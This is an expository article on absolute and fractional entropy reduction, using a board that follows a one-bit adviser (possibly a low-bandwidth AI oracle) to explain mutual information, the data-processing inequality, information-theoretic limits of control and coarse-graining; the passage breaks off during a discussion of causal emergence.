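# How a few bits can settle a decision: absolute and fractional entropy reduction

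## Bits, world states and large-scale outcomes

Entropy reduction is how much learning one thing lowers the uncertainty about another. In information theory, it is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An absolute reduction is the number of bits removed, and a fractional reduction is the share of the original uncertainty removed. The same reduction can be small by one measure and large by the other.

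Suppose a company's board must decide whether to deploy a new system. The directors cannot agree, so they commit in advance to following an adviser who can answer only yes or no. The adviser might be a consultant or an AI system, and it affects the world only through its answer.

The adviser's answer carries at most one bit, while a single character on a 1940s teletype machine could carry five. Yet the answer may decide everything the board cares about, from next year's revenue to the harm that the system might do. The adviser barely affects the world if judged by the size of its answer, but is running the company if judged by the consequences. This apparently small influence is also the appeal of a low-bandwidth Oracle, an AI system allowed only to answer questions in a few bits. Both descriptions of the adviser are accurate, and we need some definitions to reconcile them.

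### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Engineers have to build a channel before they know which messages it will carry. Shannon therefore measured the range of messages a sender could choose from, and set their meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". If all the messages are equally likely, the measure is the logarithm of their number. In base 2, the unit is the bit, short for "binary digit", a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N relays can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible positions.

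When some possibilities are likelier than others, the count needs weighting. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over every value x that X can take and p(x) is the probability of that value. One can read log₂ 1/p(x) as the surprise of seeing x. Entropy is then the average surprise. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements: small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the measure, more equally likely options mean more uncertainty, and breaking one choice into two successive choices leaves the total (suitably weighted) the same. He did not lean on the proof. The real justification of the definition, he thought, would lie in what followed from it.

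Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. If a building has a 0.01 probability of a serious fire this year, a fire would have a surprise of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Weighted by its probability, that contributes 0.0664 bits to the entropy. A year without a fire is hardly surprising and contributes 0.0144 bits, so the total is about 0.081 bits. A variable with two values never has more than one bit of entropy, and it has none only when one of the values is certain.

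Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is the average of the entropies of Y given each value of X, weighted by the probability of that value. Suppose the building has an alarm that rings in two years out of a hundred. It never misses a fire, but half of its alarms are false. In a year when the alarm is silent, there is certainly no fire, so the entropy is 0. In a year when it rings, the chance of a fire is one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits. Shannon showed that this average can never exceed the original entropy. A single observation can still increase uncertainty, as a ringing alarm does here, from 0.081 bits to 1.

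The difference between the two quantities is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes mutual information as the reduction of uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other. For the alarm and the fire, it is 0.081 − 0.02 = 0.061 bits. For the board, suppose an outsider thinks a yes and a no equally likely. If the directors always follow the adviser's answer, hearing it reduces the outsider's uncertainty about the decision from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they override the adviser one time in ten, whether the answer is yes or no, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

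### From the message to the outcome

Three variables are enough to describe the board's case and others like it.

The adviser sends a message, A. A channel that carries k binary digits allows at most 2^k different messages, so the entropy of A is at most k bits. It may well be lower. For example, a yes-or-no answer takes up one binary digit, but its entropy is only 0.081 bits for an observer who was already 99% sure of a yes.

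The micro-state, S, is the complete fine-grained description of the world after the message has arrived. In principle, it covers the position and motion of every particle, including those in the directors' brains and the company's servers. S therefore includes people's actions, such as reading the answer, speaking, signing a form or starting a machine.

A macrovariable, M, is a coarse description that one can compute from the micro-state, written M = g(S). Whether the company deployed its system is a macrovariable with two values. The winner of an election and the temperature of a room are also macrovariables. The function g exists because two worlds that match in every fine detail cannot differ in whether the company deployed its system. Coarse-graining means grouping all the micro-states that share a value of M, such as the enormous number that share the value "deployed" but differ in details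 like whether the directors stood to vote or a fly was circling the lamp.

The message is linked to the macrovariable M only through the micro-state S, so the data-processing inequality (processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another) applies to the step from S to M.

A short message can still select something long and elaborate. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) gave the example of a choice between sending the full text of the King James Bible and sending the word "Yes". If both ends know the code, a single 0 or 1 is enough to indicate which. Weaver's point was that information in Shannon's sense depends on what the sender could have said, and belongs to the whole situation of choice rather than to the message sent. The directors may likewise already have two 300-page plans, one for deploying the system and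 one for shelving it, and the adviser's answer only selects between them.

### One world, many entropies

A world's entropy can be huge or tiny, depending on how finely one describes it. Ten fair coins on a table make a world small enough to check by hand. Its micro-state is the full pattern of heads and tails, and one can define several macrovariables.

| Description of the ten coins | Possible values | Entropy in bits |
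|---|---|---|
| Full pattern of heads and tails | 1,024 | 10 |
| Number of heads | 11 | 2.71 |
| Whether the first coin shows heads | 2 | 1 |
| Whether all ten coins show heads | 2 | 0.011 |

The coins are the same in every row. What a coarse description leaves out is still there to be uncertain about, and Shannon's rule for successive choices gives the exact account. Whenever M is a function of S,

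H(S) = H(M) + H(S|M).

Of the 10 bits of uncertainty, 2.71 are about how many coins show heads and the other 7.29 are about which ones they are. If we consider the first coin instead, 1 bit is about that coin and 9 are about the rest.

Physicists often use "entropy" for a quantity that belongs to the remainder, H(S|M), which can cause confusion. *On the (Boltzmann) entropy of non-equilibrium systems* (Goldstein and Lebowitz, 2004) defines Boltzmann's entropy as the logarithm of the number of micro-states that correspond to one macrostate, that is, to one value of the macrovariable. Five heads in ten coin tosses can come about in 252 ways, so the macrostate "five heads" has a Boltzmann entropy of about 7.98 bits. The entropy of M, by contrast, measures the uncertainty about which macrostate will occur. A macrostate can contain an astronomical number of micro-states while the uncertainty about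 whether it will occur is one bit or less.

Even a small amount of matter has a very large entropy. Twelve grams of graphite, one mole, have a standard entropy of 5.74 joules per kelvin. Physical entropy and Shannon's entropy differ by a constant factor when both refer to the micro-state, and one bit corresponds to about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The graphite therefore has about 6 × 10²³ bits of entropy, or roughly one bit per atom. A company, including its staff and buildings, contains much more matter and so has much more entropy. "Deployed or not" still has an entropy of at most one bit, and the rest of the entropy is H(S|M).

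Physicists noticed this dependence on description long before anyone applied it to advisers. Jaynes (1965) contrasted the perhaps 10²⁴ microscopic coordinates and momenta that determine a system's future with the three or four quantities that people typically measure in a thermodynamic experiment. He argued that a physical object therefore has no single entropy. One experimenter may describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature, pressure and volume, and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each will find an entropy that is a function of different variables, so the entropy of the crystal is undefined until someone chooses the parameters. Grad (1961) had already attributed much of the confusion in the subject to the belief that there is only one entropy. In his view, the proper choice depends on a person's interests, the phenomena under study, the available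 precision and the method of description.

The directors' interests determine the choice. They want to know about deployment and perhaps a few consequences they could list on a page. They don't care where each air molecule in the boardroom ends up, although nearly all of the entropy lies in such details.

### Whose probabilities, and what is at stake

The entropy of a decision depends on the probabilities assigned to the outcomes as well as on how the outcomes are described, and people can reasonably assign different probabilities. On the morning of the meeting, a journalist who knows nothing about the adviser gives deployment an even chance, so for her the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. A director who has watched the adviser turn down almost every earlier proposal puts the chance at 1%, so for him the entropy is 0.081 bits. The adviser has already written the answer and knows that the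 board will follow it, so for the adviser the entropy is zero.

People with different evidence can be uncertain to different degrees about the same outcome without any of them being mistaken, so the same answer will remove a different amount of uncertainty for each. A claim that a message "removed one bit" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outcome and whose uncertainty it refers to. Once both are specified, the number can be calculated, so it is not arbitrary.

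Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their stakes. If the board tossed one fair coin to choose the colour of the lobby and another to decide on deployment, each toss would have an entropy of 1 bit. If an accident has a probability of 0.01, the entropy of whether it happens is 0.081 bits, regardless of how much harm it would do. A low entropy means that a variable has few possible values or that one value is much likelier than the rest, however much depends on the result.

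Weaver separated the engineering problem of how accurately symbols arrive from the questions of how precisely they convey a meaning and how that meaning affects what the receiver does. Shannon's theory deals in the first instance with the accuracy of symbols, while the board's case depends on what the directors do. Weaver nevertheless held that any limit on the transmission of symbols must also apply to meaning and conduct. Jaynes approached a similar subject from physics. He wrote that the number of micro-states compatible with a macrostate measures both an observer's ignorance and how closely an experimenter who can adjust only the usual large-scale quantities controls the micro-state.

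The board has given its adviser only one bit, but that bit decides whether the system goes into service. A small number of bits may therefore still carry a lot of influence, even though capping the adviser's bits would seem to cap its influence if limits on symbols carry over to conduct and entropy has something to do with control.

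## Why coarse-graining cannot add information, and which entropy reduction this covers

If the adviser's message can carry at most k bits, no later outcome can share more than k bits of information with it, however one describes the outcome. The proof is short and uses no facts about the board, the company or physics. But this bound covers only the uncertainty that someone removes by learning the message. Control theorists more often ask how much less uncertain a system is after an action than before, and a different theorem limits that quantity.

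### Proving the bound

In symbols, the guarantee is a chain of three inequalities:

I(A;M) ≤ I(A;S) ≤ H(A) ≤ k.

The last inequality holds because k binary digits allow at most 2^k messages. The middle one follows from the symmetry of mutual information, which gives I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S). Conditional entropy is never negative, so the information the message carries about the world is at most the message's own entropy, H(A).

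The first inequality is the data-processing inequality. Its proof needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information I(A;S|M), which is the average number of bits that the micro-state would still reveal about the message to someone who already knew the macrovariable. It also needs the chain rule: what a pair of variables reveals about A equals what one of them reveals plus what the other then adds. We can apply the rule to the pair S and M in either order:

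I(A;S,M) = I(A;S) + I(A;M|S)

I(A;S,M) = I(A;M) + I(A;S|M).

Since M = g(S), anyone who knows S can work out M and learns nothing from hearing it. The term I(A;M|S) is therefore zero, and equating the two lines leaves

I(A;S) = I(A;M) + I(A;S|M).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(A;M) cannot exceed I(A;S). Matsumoto and Sasa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Macroscopic Chaos Emerging from the Chemical Master Equation*, derive the inequality from the same double expansion. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, also proves it with the chain rule and compares the shrinking of information to the growth of entropy under the second law of thermodynamics.

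The equation also shows that coarse-graining loses exactly I(A;S|M) bits. The loss is zero when the micro-states that share a value of M differ only in ways that give no further information about the message. Relabelling the micro-states one for one also loses nothing, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, so any loss must come from merging them. M shares the message's full entropy only if one can reconstruct the message from M, a condition that *Quantum information theory* states for any source of information. The board that always obeys its adviser meets this condition, because anyone who learns whether the company deployed its system can infer the answer, and the minutes of the meeting would add no information about it.

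These are all averages, and *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes the inequality as a limit on what coarse-graining does "on average". A single message can exceed the cap. If an observer is 99% sure of a yes, a one-digit no has a surprise of 6.64 bits, but such answers are rare.

The inequality also provides a lower bound on mutual information. *Bootstrap Methods* considers how far violence in one province is coordinated with violence in another, when researchers have only simplified data for each. The full system must contain at least as much mutual information as they find in the simplified data. Likewise, if the board's decisions share half a bit with the adviser's answers, the world as a whole must share at least half a bit with those answers.

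### Later outcomes and chaos

The directors may care more about next year's revenue than about the decision itself. The message affects next year's world only through the state of the world just after it arrives. Chance events in between also affect next year's world, but they are unrelated to the message and so add no information about it. The same proof therefore applies to each later moment.

Chaos cannot add information to a small message either, although it turns tiny differences at the start into large ones later. Matsumoto and Sasa simulated a mixture of three chemical species with seven reactions, whose concentrations vary chaotically, and estimated how much information the concentrations at a later time carry about those at the start. Under the data-processing inequality, that amount can never rise. As the simulated system grew larger, the loss approached a steady rate equal to the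 Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a standard measure of chaos. For their reactions, the rate is about one bit every eleven units of time. Information is lost because the random timing of individual reactions blurs the state slightly, and chaos then amplifies the blur together with the original difference.

A chaotic world can therefore greatly magnify the consequences of a one-bit answer, but on average an observer can learn at most one bit about the answer from them.

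### A world of twenty bits

Different descriptions of a micro-state can lose different amounts of information. For example, suppose the micro-state is a row of twenty binary digits. The first digit copies a one-bit message, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other nineteen are set by independent tosses of a fair coin. The micro-state then has 20 bits of entropy and shares 1 bit of information with the message.

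| Macrovariable | Bits shared with the message, I(A;M) | Bits lost, I(A;S\|M) |
|---|---|---|
| Full micro-state | 1 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of the first three bits | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Number of ones among all twenty | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Parity: whether the number of ones is odd or even | 0 | 1 |

The first bit is a drastic coarse-graining, since each of its two values covers 524,288 micro-states, but it discards only coin tosses. The majority of the first three bits keeps part of the message. If the message is 1, the majority is also 1 unless both of the other digits are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Someone who hears the message can therefore predict the majority with 75% confidence rather than 50%. This reduces the entropy of the majority from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, a reduction of 0.19 bits. The number of ones keeps less of the message, because the message changes the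 count by only one, while the coin tosses typically change it by about two.

On its own, the parity of the total gives no information about the message, because the other nineteen digits make odd and even totals equally likely whatever the message is. The message does affect the parity, since changing the first digit always switches the total between odd and even, but an observer who does not know the other nineteen digits cannot see that effect. If the observer later learns them, the observer can work out the message exactly from the parity, which is why the lost information comes to one full bit.

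The inequality applies to these absolute numbers of bits. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) points out that, for predictive information in general, coarse-graining cannot raise the total but can raise a normalised fraction, because the denominator changes too.

### Entropy before and after an action

Now suppose the adviser can read the other nineteen digits before choosing the first, and always picks the digit that makes the total even. When the first digit was still a coin toss, an observer would have given odd and even equal chances. Now the total is certain to be even, and the observer can rely on this without seeing the message. The entropy of the parity has fallen from 1 bit to 0, but the mutual information between message and parity is still zero, because a variable that always has the same value has no mutual information with any other variable.

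This is a before-and-after reduction, which is the entropy of a system before an action minus its entropy afterwards, for an observer who does not see the action and receives no message at either time. The absolute reduction I(A;M) instead compares the entropy of the same outcome for two observers, one who has heard the message and one who has not.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), explain why control calls for the second comparison. If a device records where a system is without disturbing it, someone who reads the device becomes less uncertain, but the entropy is unchanged for everyone else. To reduce it for all observers, a controller has to act on the system.

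Their theorem limits how far it can do so:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

X and X′ are the system's states before and after the action, and C is the state of the controller, which selects the action. In closed-loop control, C depends on X, as when a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. In open-loop control, C is independent of X. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives the throttle and the hand brake as examples. ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction H(X) − H(X′) that a closed-loop controller achieves. ΔH_open^max is the largest reduction that any single available action could achieve, from any starting distribution, when chosen without information about X. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that the controller has about the system. Each of these bits can therefore add at most one bit of reduction to the open-loop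 maximum.

The original proof placed the system, the controller and their surroundings inside a larger closed system whose total entropy stays constant. The 2004 proof is simpler and works by fixing the controller's state. Suppose C has the value c. Someone who knows this has narrowed the possible states of the system to the distribution p(x|c), and the controller now applies a single fixed action to it. A blind controller that started from p(x|c) and took the same action would produce exactly the same result. For each c, then,

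H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ ΔH_open^max.

Averaging over the values of c gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max. An observer who does not know C is at least as uncertain on average as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). It follows that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open^max,

and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

The proof also shows why the open-loop term must allow every starting distribution, including ones that never occur in practice. Suppose a dial has eight positions. If a controller enters the dial's current position, the dial moves to 0. Otherwise it spins to a random position. The dial starts at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A controller that can see the dial learns 1 bit and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller has to guess, and even its best guess raises the entropy by about 1.2 bits, because a wrong guess sends the dial to a random position. If we used −1.2 as the open-loop term, the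 theorem would rule out the sighted controller's 1-bit reduction. The open-loop term must therefore also cover a dial that starts in a known position. A blind controller can enter that position and keep the entropy at zero, so the term is at least zero.

### The controlled-NOT gate

Touchette and Lloyd's main example uses a single bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller can leave the bit alone or flip it, as a controlled-NOT gate does. If the controller acts without measuring the bit, neither action reduces its entropy, because flipping only swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. Equal probabilities stay equal, and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9 becomes 0 with probability 0.9. The open-loop term is therefore zero.

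A controller that can read the bit does much better. It flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the bit always ends up at 0. The controller gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the limit allows.

If the sensor misreads the bit one time in ten, the final bit is wrong one time in ten and has 0.47 bits of entropy. The reduction is 0.53 bits, which equals the information gathered. The theorem sets this limit, but a controller cannot always reach it. Suppose the bit is initially 1 only one time in ten, and the sensor still misreads it one time in ten. The sensor gathers 0.21 bits of information, but the controller's mistakes leave the final bit exactly as uncertain as the original, so the reduction is zero.

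With the perfect sensor, the controller's state shares 1 bit with the bit's original value and none with its final value, which is always 0. I(X;C) is therefore very different from I(A;M), although both are mutual informations involving the sender of a signal. I(X;C) measures what the controller learned about the system before acting, while I(A;M) measures what the outcome shares with the message. The table lists four things a controller could do to a fair bit if it could also overwrite the bit.

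| What the controller does | Learned beforehand, I(X;C) | Shared with the outcome, I(C;X′) | Before-and-after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin and writes the result over the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the bit and leaves it alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the bit and flips it if it is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes 0 without looking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is like a board that follows an adviser who tosses a coin. The adviser's answer determines the decision and shares a full bit of information with it, but a journalist who hasn't heard the answer is as uncertain about the decision after the meeting as before. Touchette and Lloyd also proved something close to the opposite. When every available action changes the entropy by the same amount, a controller gets the full benefit of its information only if its own state ends up independent of the system's final state, which means that no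 one could infer from the outcome what the controller did.

A k-bit limit on an adviser also limits entropy reduction here, if knowledge of the system can reach the action only through the message. The message then serves as C, and I(X;A) cannot exceed k, so the adviser can reduce the system's entropy by at most k bits more than the best blind action could. That may be a weak restriction, since it doesn't limit how much a blind action can reduce the entropy.

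### The swap that breaks the slogan

The absolute reduction in coarse-grained entropy cannot exceed the fine-grained mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality, I(A;M) ≤ I(A;S). The same bound can fail for before-and-after reductions, as an example with two coins shows.

A coin lies on a table after a fair toss, and nobody has looked at it. A second coin lies under a cup and definitely shows heads. Someone who has seen neither coin swaps them without turning either over. The coin on the table now definitely shows heads. If the macrovariable is "what the coin on the table shows", its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0, although the person who swapped the coins gathered no information.

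The uncertainty is now about the coin under the cup. The two coins together had 1 bit of entropy before the swap, and they still have 1 bit. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, state that a deterministic process can conserve or reduce the entropy of the complete state, and that a reversible one conserves it. Swapping is reversible because a second swap undoes the first.

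Touchette and Lloyd's theorem holds here only if the open-loop term is computed for the same variable as the entropy reduction it bounds. Swapping only rearranges the micro-states, so the open-loop term is zero at the fine-grained level. Using that zero in an inequality about the coin on the table gives 1 ≤ 0 + 0, which is false. For the macrovariable, a blind swap can remove 1 bit of the visible coin's uncertainty, so the correct term is 1 and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 1 + 0.

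The conditional proof carries over to any macrovariable. Write M for its value before the action and M′ for its value after, and let D be the largest fall in its entropy that a blind action could cause from any distribution of micro-states. The same steps as before give

H(M) − H(M′) ≤ D + I(M;C).

The last term may be smaller than I(X;C), because the data-processing inequality applies to it too. But D can be much larger than the fine-grained open-loop term. For a variable with two values, the bound is useless when D = 1, because the variable's entropy can't fall by more than 1 bit anyway.

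Something similar happens in ordinary institutions. Suppose the directors are due to vote on deployment without any adviser, and the journalist thinks both results are equally likely. The chair then cancels the vote and keeps the current system in service. The journalist's uncertainty about deployment drops from 1 bit to 0, but nobody has learned how the directors would have voted. That uncertainty remains, but the macrovariable leaves it out.

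Fine-grained and coarse-grained entropy can also change differently when no one intervenes. Touchette and Lloyd note that when a system evolves reversibly, its fine-grained entropy stays constant, but its coarse-grained entropy usually rises, even without noise. A macrovariable can therefore become more or less uncertain while uncertainty about the complete micro-state stays the same, so the change in entropy at one level is a poor guide to the change at another.

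### Acting more than once

The theorem covers a single action, but most controllers act repeatedly. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extends the accounting to a series of measurements and actions. At each step, only information that the controller did not already have from its earlier actions can reduce the entropy further. For example, reading an unchanged bit twice yields 1 bit, not 2. The total reduction due to information is the sum of these new contributions, so a series of correlated measurements can never achieve more than the same number of independent ones. Cao and Feito present this as the counterpart, for repeated control of physical systems, of the single-action limit. In *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, Bania (2019) warns that a bound that adds up the information from each step without accounting for correlations can fail for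 some strategies.

A controller may also have to keep gathering information just to stop its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic motion. Each available action stretched the controller's uncertainty about the position, so the open-loop term was negative. For one of their targets, the uncertainty grew by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so the controller needed at least 0.59 bits per step to offset this growth. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller never kept the position within a narrower interval than the theorem allows. A controller whose sensor reported positions on a grid came close to the limit.

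Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, turn this into a general rule for systems in a steady state. The information rate must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random. To keep it at 0 for 70% of the time, a controller needs at least 0.49 bits in the average time between natural flips. For 99%, it needs at least 6.5 bits. At the 70% target, the controller that needs the least information deliberately flips a correct bit to the wrong value at 0.43 times the natural rate.

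So one bit may be enough for a decision that the board makes once and cannot reverse. If the directors reopen the question every month and tend to drift away from the answer, the adviser will have to keep sending bits.

### From low entropy to a chosen goal

Few people want low entropy for its own sake. A poker player whose best strategy mixes raising, calling and folding would do worse by becoming predictable. Touchette and Lloyd recognised that other control problems might need other measures, and researchers have since looked for versions of the theorem that apply to those problems.

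Simply replacing entropy with expected payoff does not work, because the open-loop term allows the most favourable starting state, and a blind controller that starts there does as well as any other. For example, if a blind controller always enters the same combination, and we let it start with a lock that has that combination, no controller can beat it. The resulting inequality is true, but it gives no reason to think that someone who opens the lock every time has learned the combination.

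Bania avoids this by keeping the actual starting distribution. He compares a strategy's expected cost with that of the best open-loop strategy, which uses no measurements, and proves that the improvement cannot exceed some non-decreasing function of the mutual information between the control signals and the system's states. That function is zero when the information is zero, so a controller can beat every open-loop strategy only if its control signals carry information about the states. The amount required depends on the problem. In Bania's simplest example, a controller tries to bring a randomly placed point to zero, and the cost is the average squared remaining distance. Each bit of information can at best divide that cost by four. A sensor whose noise is as large as the initial spread of positions supplies half a bit, which the optimal controller uses to halve the cost.

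A generalisation from 2026 replaces low entropy with a goal distribution, which specifies how often each outcome should occur. KL divergence measures, in bits, how far the distribution of actual outcomes is from this goal. The generalisation compares a policy with a blurred copy, which takes each action as often as the policy does but regardless of the situation. If the policy meets the goal exactly, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the situation as the blurred copy's average distance from the goal. If the policy falls short, the guaranteed minimum is lower, partly because of a correction term that is absent from the original theorem.

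In the umbrella example, it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The agent succeeds if it goes out suitably equipped for the weather, and it does so on 99% of days, rainy or dry. An observer who sees whether it is carrying an umbrella can therefore guess the weather correctly at least 99% of the time, which leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The agent's actions thus carry at least about 0.92 bits of information about the weather, so the agent must have learned a good deal about it.

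Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not even show that the agent looked outside. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the agent's success has 0.08 bits, so the reduction is 0.92 bits. An agent that always stays at home never succeeds, so its result is perfectly predictable and the blind reduction is 1 bit. The theorem therefore requires only 0.92 ≤ 1 + I(X;C), which holds even if the agent has learned nothing.

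Staying at home earns no credit under the goal version, because certain failure is as far from the goal as possible. If an agent is right every day, its blurred copy takes an umbrella at random on half of all days, so the copy has an even chance of being suitably equipped whatever the weather. The copy is therefore 1 bit from the goal, and the agent must have learned at least 1 bit about the weather, which is all there is to know. But the agent's actions share no information with its success, because its success is certain.

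## Dividing by the outcome's own entropy

A one-bit answer shares at most one bit with any later outcome. Whether that is a lot depends on how uncertain the outcome was to begin with. Dividing by the outcome's entropy gives the fractional reduction:

I(A;M)/H(M) = 1 − H(M|A)/H(M).

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient, or Theil's U, after the econometrician Henri Theil. It is 0 when the message provides no information about the outcome and 1 when the message fully determines it. The units cancel, so the ratio is the same whether entropy is measured in bits or another unit.

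Knowing whether the fire alarm rang removes 0.061 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about a fire, or 75%. The ratio changes if we swap the two variables. The alarm has 0.141 bits of entropy, so knowing whether there was a fire removes only 43% of the uncertainty about the alarm. For an adviser, dividing by H(M) gives the share of the decision's uncertainty that the message removes, while dividing by H(A) gives the share of the message we could recover from the decision.

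The fraction also differs from the rate at which the board follows the advice. If the board follows it 90% of the time, the adviser's answer removes only 53% of the uncertainty about the decision. If the board always does the opposite of the advice, the fraction is 100%, because anyone who hears the answer knows what the board will do.

### The ceiling on the fraction

The absolute reduction has two limits. It cannot exceed k, because of the data-processing inequality, and it cannot exceed H(M), because nobody can remove more uncertainty than there is. Dividing both limits by H(M) gives

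I(A;M)/H(M) ≤ min(1, k/H(M)).

For an adviser who can send one bit, the ceiling falls as the outcome's entropy rises:

| Outcome | Entropy in bits | Highest possible fraction for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An event with a probability of 1% | 0.08 | 100% |
| A decision with even odds | 1 | 100% |
| A fair choice among 100 options | 6.64 | about 15% |
| Twenty fair coin tosses | 20 | 5% |
| A million fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | one millionth |

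The bit limit constrains the fraction only when the outcome has more than k bits of entropy. A yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of entropy, so even a one-bit channel places no limit on the fraction. With ten bits, the same is true of any outcome with up to 1,024 values.

A message can reach each ceiling in the table. For the choice among 100 options, for example, it can indicate whether the choice is in the first fifty or the last fifty. In other cases, a message cannot quite reach the ceiling. Three equally likely options have 1.58 bits of entropy, so the ceiling is 63%. The best yes-or-no message separates one option from the other two, which removes 0.92 bits, or 58%.

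### When coarse-graining raises the fraction

In the world of twenty binary digits, only the first digit copies the message. Each fractional reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the macrovariable's entropy.

| Macrovariable | Entropy, H(M) | Bits shared with the message | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full micro-state | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Majority of the first three bits | 1 | 0.19 | 19% |
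| Number of ones among all twenty | 3.21 | 0.04 | about 1% |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Unlike the absolute numbers, the fractions fall on both sides of the micro-state's value, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the message shares some information with the micro-state, and M has more than one possible value. Coarse-graining raises the fraction when

I(A;M)/H(M) > I(A;S)/H(S).

Since H(M) and I(A;S) are both positive, we can rearrange this as

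I(A;M)/I(A;S) > H(M)/H(S).

The left side is the proportion of the shared information that remains after coarse-graining, and the right side is the proportion of the entropy that remains. The fraction therefore rises exactly when coarse-graining removes a larger proportion of the entropy than of the shared information.

The majority of the first three bits keeps 19% of the information and 5% of the entropy, so the fraction rises from 5% to 19%. The number of ones keeps 4% of the information and 16% of the entropy, so the fraction falls from 5% to about 1%. Parity keeps none of the information and 5% of the entropy, so the fraction falls to zero.

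The contrast is far greater for the company. Its micro-state has more than 6 × 10²³ bits of entropy, and the adviser's answer removes at most one of them. If the directors always follow the answer, it also removes all of the decision's entropy. The decision then has almost none of the micro-state's entropy but still contains all of its information about the answer.

Anyone who chooses the macrovariable afterwards can easily find one whose entropy the message reduced by 100%. For example, if some record of the message survives, "what the adviser said" is a macrovariable, and the message removes all of its entropy. A high fraction is therefore informative only if people had some other reason to care about the outcome.

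### What each number is good for

The absolute number works like a budget. If two outcomes M₁ and M₂ are independent of each other, then

I(A;M₁) + I(A;M₂) ≤ I(A;M₁,M₂) ≤ k,

so bits that the message shares with one outcome are no longer available for the other. Suppose the directors must also decide whether to open a second office. A one-bit adviser cannot settle both decisions if they are independent and each has even odds. The directors could tie both to the same answer, so that a yes means deploying the system and opening the office. The answer would then remove 100% of the entropy of each decision, but the decisions would no longer be independent. Only two of the four combinations could occur, and the pair would have one bit of entropy between them.

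Fractions do not add up in this way, so they are no use for budgeting, but they are better for judging how much of a particular outcome is still uncertain. The adviser needs the same channel to send one bit whether the outcome has 20 bits of entropy or one. In the first case 19 bits of uncertainty remain, as much as in a fair choice among 524,288 possibilities, while in the second case none remains.

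Reports of the fraction should include H(M), because the fraction alone doesn't show how uncertain the outcome was beforehand. It can be 100% even for an outcome that was almost certain. If the outcome was completely certain, H(M) is zero and the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. This happens with the controller that always makes the total of the twenty digits even.

Considering nearly certain outcomes does not give a natural value for 0/0 either. However small an event's probability, one message may determine whether it happens while another is unrelated to it. As the probability approaches zero, the fractional reduction stays at 100% for the first message and 0% for the second, while the absolute reduction approaches zero for both.

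### Can a coarse description carry more information?

Research on "causal emergence" appears to contradict the data-processing inequality. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, built small model systems whose large-scale behaviour follows entirely from their small-scale rules. They found that effective information, their measure of causation, can still be highest at the large scale. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argued that a coarse description of a system can therefore be more informative than a complete one. If the same were true of I(A;M), a one-bit answer might share more than one bit with some large-scale outcome.

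To calculate effective information, an experimenter sets a system to each of its n possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter sets and the state that follows. It also equals the average KL divergence of each starting state's distribution of next states from the average of those distributions.

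Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it stays where it is. If the experimenter starts the system in each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is 3 bits. Even when the starting state is known, seven times out of eight there are still seven equally likely next states, which leaves an average of ⅞ × log₂ 7, or about 2.46 bits. The effective information is the difference, about 0.54 bits.

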